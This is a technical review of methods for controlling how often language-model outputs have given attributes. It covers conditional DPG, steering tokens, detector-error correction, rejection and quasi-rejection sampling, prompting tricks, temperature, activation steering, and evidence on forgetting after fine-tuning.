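Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, extended DPG to models that respond to prompts. Let a(x|c) be the base model's probability of output x given prompt c, and let b(x,c) be 1 if the output obeys a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The target for prompt c is

p_c(x) = a(x|c) · b(x,c) / Z_c

Conditional DPG trains one model π to approximate all these targets, by minimising the cross-entropy averaged over prompts. The direction of each update is

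average over c, and over x from π, of ( a(x|c) · b(x,c) / (Z_c · π(x|c)) ) · ∇ln π(x|c)

Apart from Z_c, this is the DPG update with the model as its own proposal. Unlike the single Z of the original algorithm, Z_c varies from prompt to prompt, so the learning rate can't absorb it. For a rule of this kind, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out, it is the share of the base model's outputs for that prompt that pass. The program therefore has to estimate it for each prompt:

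1. Draw 32 prompts, and sample 32 outputs for each from the current model (64 in the experiments with code).
2. For each prompt, estimate Z_c as the average of a(x|c) · b(x,c) / π(x|c) over its outputs.
3. Divide each output's weight by the estimate for its own prompt, and update the model.

Using a single constant for all prompts would multiply each prompt's influence by its Z_c. If the base model obeys the rule 50% of the time on one prompt and 0.6% of the time on another, the first has 83 times as much influence, although the second needs the training more. A real network has to compromise between prompts, so the single constant shifts the result towards prompts on which the base model already obeyed the rule often. The optimum would stay the same for a network that could match every target exactly, because reweighting the prompts doesn't change what is best for any one of them.

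Estimating Z_c reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. At a pass rate of 0.6%, only 17.5% of sets of 32 outputs contain at least one that passes, and the other sets contribute nothing. Early in training, the difficult prompt therefore has about 18% of the easy one's influence, compared with 1.2% without the estimate.

### Translation, summaries and code

The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used the smallest version of Google's T5 and a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo. In the first experiment, T5 translated sentences from the European Parliament into French, and every number word, such as "two", had to become a digit. The share of translations that followed this rule rose from 0.6% to about 70%. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, hardly fell, and a small drop was unavoidable because the human translators almost never used digits.

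REINFORCE also learned to satisfy the rule, but it did so by appending digits. Its sample translations start with a few words of French and continue with dozens of numbers, and BLEU collapsed. PPO with a divergence penalty stayed close to T5 but did not raise the share of translations that satisfied the rule. DPG with a single constant did much worse than conditional DPG.

Some of the remaining 30% may be due to the rule itself, a simple table lookup that also requires a "1" when "one" is a pronoun. For example, one sample sentence calls Turkey's position a thorny question "and one that" had caused much debate. Conditional DPG's translation fails the rule even though it is ordinary French, while REINFORCE's output passes even though it is a string of digits.

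In the second experiment, T5 summarised news articles. Each summary had to contain at least four named entities, such as people or places, all of them from the article. Conditional DPG was the only method that steadily approached its targets. Its summaries named more entities, a larger share of which were in the article, and overlapped more with human-written summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that T5 had originally named too few entities. REINFORCE filled its summaries with names that were no more accurate than before. Conditional DPG's improvement was limited, as most of the five randomly chosen summaries in the paper's appendix still break the rule.

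In the third experiment, GPT-Neo completed Python functions. The share that compiled rose from about 40% to 65%, while the functions kept their usual length and complexity. Models trained with REINFORCE wrote shorter functions, which have fewer places for mistakes, and those trained with PPO wrote long, repetitive ones. A function with valid syntax compiles even if it does the wrong thing. The single constant worked nearly as well as separate estimates of Z_c for each prompt, because Z_c varied less between prompts than in the summarisation task.

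Korbak and colleagues measured quality only on the task they trained the model for, as in their other paper on DPG. T5 can both translate and summarise, but they don't report whether the translation model could still summarise.

### Choosing the attribute before writing the text

None of these rules sets a share such as 50%. Korbak and colleagues leave setting such a share to future work, and it would require a separate λ for every prompt. For a yes-or-no feature, λ can be calculated from how often the base model's outputs for the prompt have the feature, but 32 outputs are too few to estimate that frequency well. If the true frequency is 10%, λ has a standard error of about 0.6, which is enough to move the resulting share from 50% to 36% or 64%. About one in 30 sets of 32 outputs would contain no output with the feature.

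One can sample from the target distribution without λ by first choosing a group at the desired rate and then drawing a text from the base model's distribution within that group. This works because the target distribution keeps the base model's proportions within each group.

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) assign a "steering token" to each value of an attribute, for example "0" for male and "1" for female. The model reads the prompt and gives each steering token a probability. The program then draws one, appends it to the prompt, and has the model write the rest.

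Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the KL divergence of the steering tokens' probabilities from the desired shares. The network computes these probabilities directly, so this loss is exact and doesn't require estimating the shares from finished texts. The second loss, which comes from Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), is meant to make the text match its token. It makes desirable sequences more probable and undesirable ones less probable, relative to a copy of the original model.

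The desirable sequences for each occupation are 100 responses in the desired proportions, each preceded by the correct token. For each one, Jiang and colleagues add an undesirable sequence with a different token and a response that matches that token. The token and response therefore match in both kinds of sequence, and with an even target, sequences about women are desirable as often as they are undesirable. The model probably learns the link between token and text mostly from these matching pairs. Nothing in the training data ensures that the responses within each group keep the base model's proportions, as the ideal two-step procedure would.

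A program outside the model can choose the attribute. In an experiment from *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), the program sets the gender shares at 50/50 or 75/25 and adds a gender to each request for a biography. The steering token is more flexible because its probability can depend on the prompt.

### Results on short answers

Jiang and colleagues tested four models on 25 British and 14 American occupations. The main test was not a story but a question, "What is the gender of the [occupation]?", in 100 different wordings for each occupation. The desired shares were either even or taken from labour statistics. For race and sentiment, they were always even. The error for an occupation is the average absolute difference between the actual and desired shares, so the model with 10% female engineers and 90% female nurses would score 0.40. These are the mean errors for the seven-billion-parameter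 Qwen2.5:

| Attribute and target | Untreated | Explicit instructions | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, UK statistics | 0.132 | 0.209 | 0.144 | 0.193 | 0.093 |
| Gender, UK even | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.080 | 0.500 | 0.046 |
| Gender, US statistics | 0.130 | 0.231 | 0.247 | 0.177 | 0.086 |
| Gender, US even | 0.306 | 0.409 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.061 |
| Race, even | 0.319 | 0.240 | 0.123 | 0.264 | 0.111 |
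| Sentiment, even | 0.405 | 0.444 | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.114 |
| Mean | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.085 |

The explicit instructions, which stated the desired shares in the prompt, increased the errors on average. A model answering one request has no access to its other answers, so it has no running total to correct. If the prompt specifies 90% men, "male" is the most natural answer every time.

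Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its error was 0.500 for all four models and every occupation. With an even target, this means that the model gave one gender every time, so the shares were 100% and 0% instead of 50% each. Jiang and colleagues explain that preference methods push a model towards a single best response. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the pairs favour women as often as men, the average DPO loss is lowest when the model keeps its original odds between them. The collapse must therefore come from how the training went rather than from the solution that minimises the loss.

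The worst possible score differs between rows of the table. A model that always gives the same answer scores worst, with 0.5 for two possible values, 0.444 for three (as for sentiment) and 0.32 for five (as for race). The untreated model's 0.319 for race is therefore nearly as bad as possible. With explicit instructions, the model expressed the same sentiment every time, and its 0.240 for race is consistent with naming only two of the five groups. Relative to the worst possible score, the steering tokens worked less well for race, where 0.111 is about a third of that score, than for gender.

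Removing the first loss raised the mean error of the steering-token method from 0.085 to about 0.26. Without KTO, it rose to only about 0.12, mostly because of larger errors on the American labour statistics, while the errors for even gender shares hardly changed.

### How much of the error is chance?

With 100 answers, even a perfectly balanced model would have an expected error of 0.04, because a share of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points and the average size of a chance deviation is about 0.8 times that. A score of 0.046 is therefore close to the lowest one could expect.

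The variation between occupations agrees with this. If every British occupation had a true share of 50%, chance alone would give the individual errors a standard deviation of 0.030, which is the figure Jiang and colleagues report. The mean over 25 occupations would have a standard error of 0.006, so the British mean of 0.046 is only one standard error above what chance would give. The American mean of 0.061 is more than two standard errors above it, so some of those shares were probably a little off 50%.

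Chance can also make individual prompts appear to miss the target. If a model were perfectly balanced on 1,000 prompts and an auditor took 100 samples from each, more than 50 prompts would appear to be at least ten percentage points off. Retesting those prompts with new samples would show which deviations are real.

An average over wordings can hide errors, just as an average over professions can. The 100 answers for each occupation came from 100 differently worded questions, so a model that always produced "female" for half of the wordings and "male" for the other half would look balanced. When Jiang and colleagues read the probabilities of the gender words directly from the network, the mean error for the even British target was 0.14 instead of 0.046, even though this measurement has no sampling noise. Errors in opposite directions on different wordings could explain the difference, but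 Jiang and colleagues don't discuss it.

The shares also depend on the sampling settings. The main tests used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them before rescaling. If a steering token had a probability of 21%, the share of women among American software developers, it would drop to 6.6%, though an even split would stay even. Jiang and colleagues found that their method had the lowest error at every setting they tried, except when the target was the American labour statistics.

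### Stories, new occupations and other abilities

The method failed to control gender in stories. When the prompt asked for a day in the life of someone with a given occupation, training left the seven-billion-parameter Qwen's error unchanged at 0.34 for the even British target and 0.38 for the American one. The other three models improved by at most 0.01 on the even targets. Sentiment was easier to control. Qwen's error fell from 0.42 to 0.32, and the other models' errors fell further. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's own associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer.

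If so, the weak point is the second step, in which the text has to match the token. CGM-relax measures the gender in the finished story, so its loss would reflect such a mismatch, and it removed most of the imbalance in Gemma's stories. The comparison is only rough because the prompts and models differed. The error may also come from the measurement. A language model, Qwen3-30B, labeled the gender in each story. If it based the label on the occupation when the text gave no clear sign, no training could have lowered the error by much. Jiang and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels were.

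On short answers, they did test whether the method carries over to occupations outside the training set, by training on the British occupations and testing on the American ones, which are mostly different. Qwen's errors were 0.078 with labour statistics as the target and 0.050 with even shares, about as low as after training on the American occupations themselves. With even shares, however, the two Llama models had errors of 0.134 and 0.120, and ordinary fine-tuning did better. Smith and colleagues' adapter also had mixed effects on new professions.

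They also tested general abilities, though only for the two Qwen models trained on the British labour statistics:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 1.5B before | 1.5B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 26.9 | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.4 | 81.1 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 59.4 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.6 | 65.2 | 42.9 | 42.2 |

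The mathematics scores are good evidence that mathematical ability survived. The MMLU scores are weak evidence because they are near 25%, which is what guessing gives on four-option questions. A model that solves 81% of the mathematics problems should score far higher, so the test was probably run incorrectly. The largest drop, 2.4 points on IFEval, could be chance, since that test has only about 500 prompts. None of the four tests covers the models trained on even targets or on stories.

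### Errors in the detector

Even with unlimited samples, a measured share is only as good as the program that labels the texts. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the stories about women (its sensitivity) and 90% of those about men (its specificity). It then reports

measured share = true share × 0.95 + (1 − true share) × 0.10

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language models that grade other models:

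true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector measures a share of 50%, the true share is 0.40/0.85, or 47%. A true share of 50% therefore requires a target of 52.5% for the measured share.

The error is larger for rare features. If 7.4% of the biography model's outputs were about women, this detector would report 16.3%, because it would count 10% of the many biographies of men as women's. The detector overstates any share below two thirds and understates any share above it. It also makes changes look smaller, so a true rise from 7.4% to 50%, which is 42.6 points, would appear as 36.2 points.

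To find the sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the texts by hand, which adds uncertainty. By the formula Lee and colleagues use, 100 hand-labelled stories about women and 100 about men leave a standard error of 2.2 percentage points in the corrected share. Reducing this error further requires hand-labelling more stories, not just generating more.

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which is risky when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a judge's accuracy on two models' answers as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to a confident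 conclusion in the wrong direction.

Something similar could happen after an intervention. Suppose the true share of women is 50% both before and after training, but the new stories are less explicit about gender and the detector's specificity falls from 90% to 80%. Its reading rises from 52.5% to 57.5%. Correcting both figures with the old error rates gives 50% and 56%, a false increase. Training against a detector makes such a shift more likely, because stories about men that the detector misclassifies as stories about women also count towards the target. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model, which here means hand-labelling texts from both the base model and the fine-tuned model.

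When a rate must hold on every prompt, the detector also needs to be checked on different kinds of prompt. Suppose it labels 20% of male nurses as women and 20% of female engineers as men, and makes no other mistakes. If a model's true share of women is 50% in both professions, the detector will measure 60% among nurses and 40% among engineers. Training the model until both measurements are 50% would change the true shares to 37.5% and 62.5%, while the average over both professions stayed at 50%.

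## Changing the statistics without changing the weights

Fine-tuning a model for one prompt can affect its output for others, because all prompts share the same weights. Filtering the output, rewording the prompt and altering the internal computation as the model runs all leave the weights unchanged. An operator can apply these methods only to the requests that need them, and can switch them off to get the base model back. But any extra computation they require recurs with every use.

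### Filtering finished texts

The filter described earlier for the biographies keeps every text about a woman and 8% of the others. It passes 14.8% of the drafts, so each finished biography takes 6.8 drafts on average. If the detector makes no mistakes, the result is exactly the target distribution, because the filter raises the odds that a biography is about a woman by the same factor of 12.5 as the exponential tilt and does not select on anything else about the text.

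This is a case of rejection sampling. Let P(x) be a score proportional to the target probability, and let q be the proposal, the model that supplies the drafts. Rejection sampling keeps draft x with probability P(x)/(β·q(x)). The constant β (unrelated to the penalty weight in reinforcement learning) must be at least as large as the largest value of P(x)/q(x), or some of these probabilities would exceed 1. With the base model as the proposal, the largest value is 12.5. Setting β to 12.5 gives Z/β = 1.85/12.5, so 14.8% of drafts are kept.

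To make a feature more common, the filter can keep at most a fraction of drafts equal to the feature's base prevalence divided by the desired one. Bringing "vampire" from one text in 10,000 to half of all texts would require 5,000 drafts for each text kept. For independent features, the number of drafts multiplies with each feature added. Raising ten features from 50% to 80% each takes 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, drafts per text, and raising 100 of them takes more than 10²⁰. In simulation, fine-tuning with CGM-relax removed most of the error for 1,000 such features, so of the two methods, only fine-tuning is practical with many constraints.

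The filter needs to know the base prevalence, which differs from prompt to prompt. A program can avoid this by flipping a coin to choose a woman or a man, then generating drafts until one matches. This produces the exact target distribution for any prompt, as long as the base model sometimes produces both. A woman takes 13.5 drafts on average and a man 1.1, so the overall average is 7.3, slightly more than the filter's 6.8.

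### Quasi-rejection sampling

Filtering wastes fewer drafts if they come from a model that already produces the feature often, such as one fine-tuned with DPG. But with such a proposal nobody knows the largest value of P(x)/q(x), and there may not be one. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, let the user choose any β and keep each draft with probability

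min( 1, P(x) / (β·q(x)) )

They call this quasi-rejection sampling. Its output probabilities are proportional to min(P(x), β·q(x)), so texts whose ratio exceeds β come out too rarely. A higher β reduces this error but discards more drafts. For the biographies, with the unmodified model as the proposal, the trade-off is easy to calculate:

| β | Drafts kept | Women in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.4% |
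| 2.5 | 44.4% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 25.9% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 12.5 | 14.8% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 7.4% | 50.0% |

At 12.5 the method becomes ordinary rejection sampling, and anything higher only wastes drafts.

With a trained proposal, the user needs some other way to know how large the error is. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most the target's probability of producing a text whose ratio exceeds β. This bound can be loose. At β = 10 in the table it is 50 percentage points, while the actual distance is 5.6. They therefore also estimate the distance itself from a set of drafts. With w(x) = P(x)/q(x),

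distance ≈ ½ · average of | w(x)/Z − min(w(x), β)/Z_β |

where Z and Z_β are the averages of w(x) and min(w(x), β). The same drafts serve for every β, so the user can see the whole trade-off before choosing. Like other importance-sampling estimates, though, this one misses any kind of text that is absent from the drafts. If the proposal cannot produce that kind at all, no value of β will bring it back.

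One test with a known answer used quasi-rejection sampling to draw from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with a mean of 11 by filtering samples from one with a mean of 10. Ordinary rejection sampling is impossible here because the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's grows without limit as the count rises. Quasi-rejection sampling kept a quarter of the samples and came within 0.0001 of the target in total variation distance.

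They then returned to the GPT-2 biographies, all of which should be about scientists and half about women. They used Khalifa and colleagues' DPG model as the proposal, and its biographies were 69.0% about scientists and 27.3% about women. Keeping one draft in ten raised these shares to 99.7% and 44.8%, and keeping one in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%.

At one draft in ten, the total variation distance from the target was still 0.27, even though the shares looked good. Errors in the two shares can explain less than 0.06 of that. At least 0.21 must come from wrong proportions among the biographies within each group, which checking only the shares would not reveal.

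A trained proposal doesn't always need fewer drafts than filtering the unmodified model, either. Women scientists made up 0.14% of the unmodified model's biographies. Keeping all of them, and an equal number of men scientists, would leave about one draft in 360 and match the target exactly, whereas the trained proposal gave 49.5% when keeping one in a thousand. The trained proposal is useful when an approximate result is good enough, since keeping one draft in ten requires about 1/36 as many drafts as the exact filter.

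### Training a model to be filtered

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, train a model to propose drafts and add a simpler filter that keeps every draft that obeys a rule. They argue that training alone can't rule out forbidden text, because fine-tuning never lowers any token's probability to exactly zero. They also prove that for some rules no efficient language model can match the target distribution unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

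The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. Checking a solution is easy. But a model that matched the target would write only solvable puzzles, so its probabilities would reveal whether any given puzzle has a solution, which is hard to compute. The theorem concerns specially constructed cases and doesn't rule out generating a balanced set of biographies.

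Their method, GUARD, trains the proposal with DPG and then filters its output. If r is the share of drafts that obey the rule and g is the distribution after filtering, then

D(p ‖ q) = D(p ‖ g) + ln(1/r)

The left side, the divergence that DPG minimises, is the sum of the distortion left after filtering and the logarithm of the number of drafts per text, so lowering it limits both. In the "amazing" experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues, GUARD's filter would have kept 57% of the drafts and left 0.91 nats of distortion, while quasi-rejection sampling kept 10% and left 0.08 nats.

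Kim and colleagues repeated the "amazing" task with Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that used the word in one of 435 short texts. After training on 800,000 samples, the model used it in 41.6% of drafts, so the average number of drafts needed to get one text with the word fell from 435 to 2.4. After about 1,850 such texts, the drafts saved outnumber the training samples, though a training sample takes more computation than a draft. In a second task, GPT-2 had to give a happy ending to a story with a negative opening. The share of acceptable drafts rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

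GUARD handles only yes-or-no rules, but a program could combine it with the coin flip. For the biographies, the program would use a proposal trained to write about women, and the base model for men, since it already writes plenty about them. If 41.6% of the proposal's drafts were about women, the average number of drafts per biography would fall from 7.3 to 1.7. The women's biographies would keep any distortion left by the proposal.

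Some newer methods save computation by checking the rule before a text is finished, but this can distort the distribution of outputs. Suppose a model starts half its texts with "A" and half with "B", and that 10% of the "A" texts and 90% of the "B" texts obey the rule. If we discard the texts that break the rule, 10% of the remaining texts start with "A". A method that only blocks tokens after which the rule is certain to fail would still start half of them with "A", because either opening can lead to a valid text. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, compute weights with which a sampler can correct this distortion. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, instead record beginnings that have already broken the rule and remove their probability from later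 draws. This gives the same distribution as plain rejection with less computation per valid text.

### Stating the share in the prompt

Kim and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the word "amazing" in place of a trained proposal. The prompt raised the share of usable drafts, but the filtered texts were far from the target distribution. They repeated one another more, with a five-word overlap (Self-BLEU) of 16%, compared with 3% for the target and 4% for GUARD. "Amazing" also tended to appear near the beginning, whereas its position varied in the target.

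It is also hard to control how often a model gives each answer by prompting, because a model that handles each request separately has no record of its earlier answers. If the model answers "heads" or "tails" immediately, its long-run share of heads is the probability that the network assigns to "heads". A prompt asking for 30% heads therefore works only if it makes the network assign "heads" a probability of 0.3.

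Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tested this on five models. They made 100 requests per test, repeated each test ten times, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the answers from the stated probabilities. They then added an instruction to write a random string first and derive the answer from it. The table gives the divergence, multiplied by 1,000, before and after this change. Of the nine options, one had a probability of 36% and the other eight had 8% each.

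| Model | Fair coin | Coin with 30% heads | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 111.5 → 3.5 | 297.3 → 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 → 4.4 | 117.3 → 9.6 | 290.3 → 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.3 → 0.9 | 86.1 → 13.1 | 61.6 → 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 109.5 → 2.5 | 260.6 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 → 3.0 | 69.6 → 1.5 | 138.2 → 18.1 |
| Random-number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 |

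For the uneven coin, GPT-4o's divergence was 117.3 in every repetition, the value for a model that always answers "tails". With the random string it fell to 9.6, which corresponds to missing the target of 30% heads by about 13 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 came as close to the target as a random-number generator would.

The method works because a string of characters gives the model many small random choices instead of one. A common strategy was to add the character codes and take the remainder after division. For the coin with 30% heads, the model can divide the sum by ten and answer "heads" if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. The characters needn't be perfectly random. If each of ten independent characters has an even code 70% of the time, their sum is even 50.005% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove a bound on this kind of error that shrinks with every added character.

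This method depends on the model doing the arithmetic, and Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may fail. A model can also take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which is usually much less random than the whole string. Misaki and Akiba also found that supplying a random string from outside improved DeepSeek-R1's answers, though less than its own strings did when the desired probabilities were uneven. If the options are known in advance, a program can make the random choice and put the result in the prompt.

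Open-ended requests have no list of options to choose from. On the NoveltyBench benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.2 distinct answers in eight attempts with the random string and 4.7 without it. The benchmark's utility score rose from 5.17 to 5.92 with the string, but raising only the temperature, from 0.6 to 1.0, gave 6.03. Misaki and Akiba warn that when a question has one correct answer, the instruction does not help and could distract the model. An operator would therefore want to leave it out of requests for facts or calculations.

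### Asking for several answers at once

A model can keep count within a single reply because its earlier output is part of its input. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this by asking a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. They believe that chat models lose variety partly because human raters favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, the raters preferred the answer to which a pretrained model assigned the higher probability.

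Suppose training rewards quality, adds a bonus of α·ln a(x) for familiar text, where a is the pretrained model, and penalises departure from a with weight β. The optimal model then gives x a probability proportional to a(x)^(1+α/β) times the usual factor for quality. If α equals β, an answer that was three times as likely as an equally good one becomes nine times as likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking for a distribution instead of one answer recovers much of the pretrained model's variety.

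They compared their prompt with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The dice and question results are averages over several models. Each question, such as "Name a US state", had at least 20 correct answers.

| | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice rolls: KL divergence from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Questions: share of correct answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% |
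| Questions: precision | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1's stories: diversity | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4.1's stories: quality | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities as well adds little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly concludes that asking for a list with probabilities works about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities in the user's prompt lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% but raised that of an eight-billion-parameter Llama from 92.4% to 93.8%.

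Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't sacrifice factual accuracy, but precision on the open-ended questions fell from almost 100% to 96%, the same drop as when the model was asked for a plain list. They tested commonsense reasoning and safety separately. Story quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by at least three points for six of the nine models in their table and hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Asking for further batches in the same conversation avoided much of this loss. GPT-4.1 then scored 58.9, compared with 59.7 for single stories.

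Outputs can also become more varied and still occur in the wrong proportions. Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom another model was asking to donate to a charity, and compared their donations with those of real participants. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions fell from 39 to 20 percentage points on average, while a small Llama fine-tuned on the human conversations reached 12 points. The average error for individual conversations fell only from 0.649 to 0.625, so the models matched the overall spread of donations better but were not much better at predicting how much each person would give.

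A list helps with the lawyer stories because the prompt can ask for ten stories, five of them about women, and a program can pick one at random. The model then writes ten stories for each one used, more than the 6.8 drafts the exact filter needs for the biographies. The stories in the batch may also differ from those the model would have written separately.

### Temperature

The sampling temperature T also affects variety. At each step, the program raises the probability of every token to the power 1/T and rescales. Temperatures above 1 make rare tokens more common, and temperatures below 1 make them rarer.

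An exponential tilt changes the relative probability of two texts only if their features differ, whereas temperature changes every difference in probability, whether it concerns gender, spelling or grammar. Suppose one token decides whether a biography is about a woman, with a probability of 7.4%. A temperature of 2 raises this to 22%, and reaching 40% takes a temperature of about 6.2. At that temperature, a nonsensical token that was a thousand times less likely than a sensible one becomes only three times less likely, and the text becomes incoherent. No temperature can raise the probability to 50% or more.

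Large changes in temperature are harmful, though the NoveltyBench scores at a temperature of 1.0 suggest that small ones can be harmless. Raising the sampling noise of the protein model Genie2 had a similar effect, and 74% of its structures failed. Temperature can't make one rare feature more common while leaving the others alone, so it is a poor way to control how often a feature appears.

### Steering internal activations

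Activation steering changes a language model's activations while it processes text. Activations are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer, and later layers use them to compute the probabilities of the next token.

1. Run the model on many texts about women and many about men.
2. Average the activations h at a chosen layer, separately for each set.
3. Subtract the averages to get a direction, v = mean(h for women) − mean(h for men).
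4. While the model writes, replace h with h + s·v at that layer.

The number s is the steering strength. The additional computation is tiny, so steering is far cheaper to run than a filter.

However, a strength does not correspond to any prevalence until someone has calibrated it by sampling. If the rest of the network responded in a perfectly regular way, each unit of strength would add a constant k to the log-odds of a woman:

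ln( share/(1 − share) ) = ln( b/(1 − b) ) + k·s

Raising the share from 7.4% to 50% would then need s = 2.53/k. But k depends on the layer, the length of v and the prompt, and the response can change at high strengths. Suppose 20% of the texts sampled at s = 2 are about women. The formula then gives k = 0.57 and predicts a 50% share at an s of about 4.4. Checking that prediction requires another sample, and with 1,000 texts the measured share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

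The calibration may hold only for the prompts in the sample. In the model whose engineers are 10% women and whose nurses are 90% women, a push that raises the share of women among engineers to 50% would also raise it among nurses to 98.8%, if it shifted the log-odds equally for both. Bringing both to 50% requires steering in opposite directions, so the program would have to recognise the profession first.

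Steering can change a model's abilities even though the weights stay the same, because those abilities also depend on the activations that steering alters. If a later layer measures some other property by the product u·h, adding s·v to h changes that measurement by s·(u·v), which is zero only if u and v are perpendicular.

Subtracting averages makes such an overlap likely. In the earlier invented example, sport was the subject of 20% of the men's biographies and 10% of the women's. The direction from men to women would also point slightly away from sport, so steering along it could make sport rarer even among the women's biographies. The exact target avoids this because it keeps the proportions within each group. Using pairs of texts that differ only in gender would reduce the problem, but only for the traits that someone thought to match.

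Strong steering can cause damage even without an overlap. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard length before passing them to the next layer. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activations and three times as long, rescaling shrinks the original activations to 1/√10, or about 32%, of their usual size. The information that later layers use for grammar or arithmetic shrinks by the same factor.

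Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering and social bias found both kinds of side effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. It took its steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, some of which people can interpret. Moderate steering changed bias scores with little loss on tests of knowledge, but stronger steering lowered the test scores. Some features that seemed related to gender bias also changed the scores for age bias, so the contexts in which a feature was active did not reliably predict the effects of steering it. Calibrating the steering strength therefore requires measuring both the share of women and unrelated behaviour at each setting, because the strength that reaches 50% may be too high for the model to still work well.

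## Does closeness to the base model predict what is forgotten?

Someone who corrects the share of women among a model's fictional lawyers can check the result by counting, but can't test everything else the model could do. Distributional methods therefore keep the divergence from the base model small, on the assumption that a model close to the original keeps its abilities. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only for the measured prompts, and only at tiny divergences. Otherwise, support for the assumption has to come from experiments in which researchers train a model on a new task and then test it on unrelated ones. When the training is meant to make the model follow instructions or human preferences, researchers call the loss of performance on other tasks the alignment tax. None of the experiments below trained a model to produce a set share, such as 50% women, so applying their results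 to distributional constraints is an extrapolation.

### The evidence from *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes fixed example answers more probable, and these examples came from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

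At the same level of skill on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had lost almost nothing on the benchmarks, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost a lot. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss elsewhere. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that they could run hundreds of times. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothes. The runs differed in method, labels and learning rate, but forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against D(base ‖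 new), averaged over the digit pictures. The curve explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the toy task. Total variation distance had an R² of 0.80, and changes in weights or internal activations had R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. The divergence in the opposite direction, D(new ‖ base), had an R² of 0.93, so the choice of direction made little difference.

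Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by computing digit labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the base model's own answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They then trained another network on the answers of one that had gone through reinforcement learning, and it forgot roughly as little as its teacher. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the model's final distribution than on the training algorithm.

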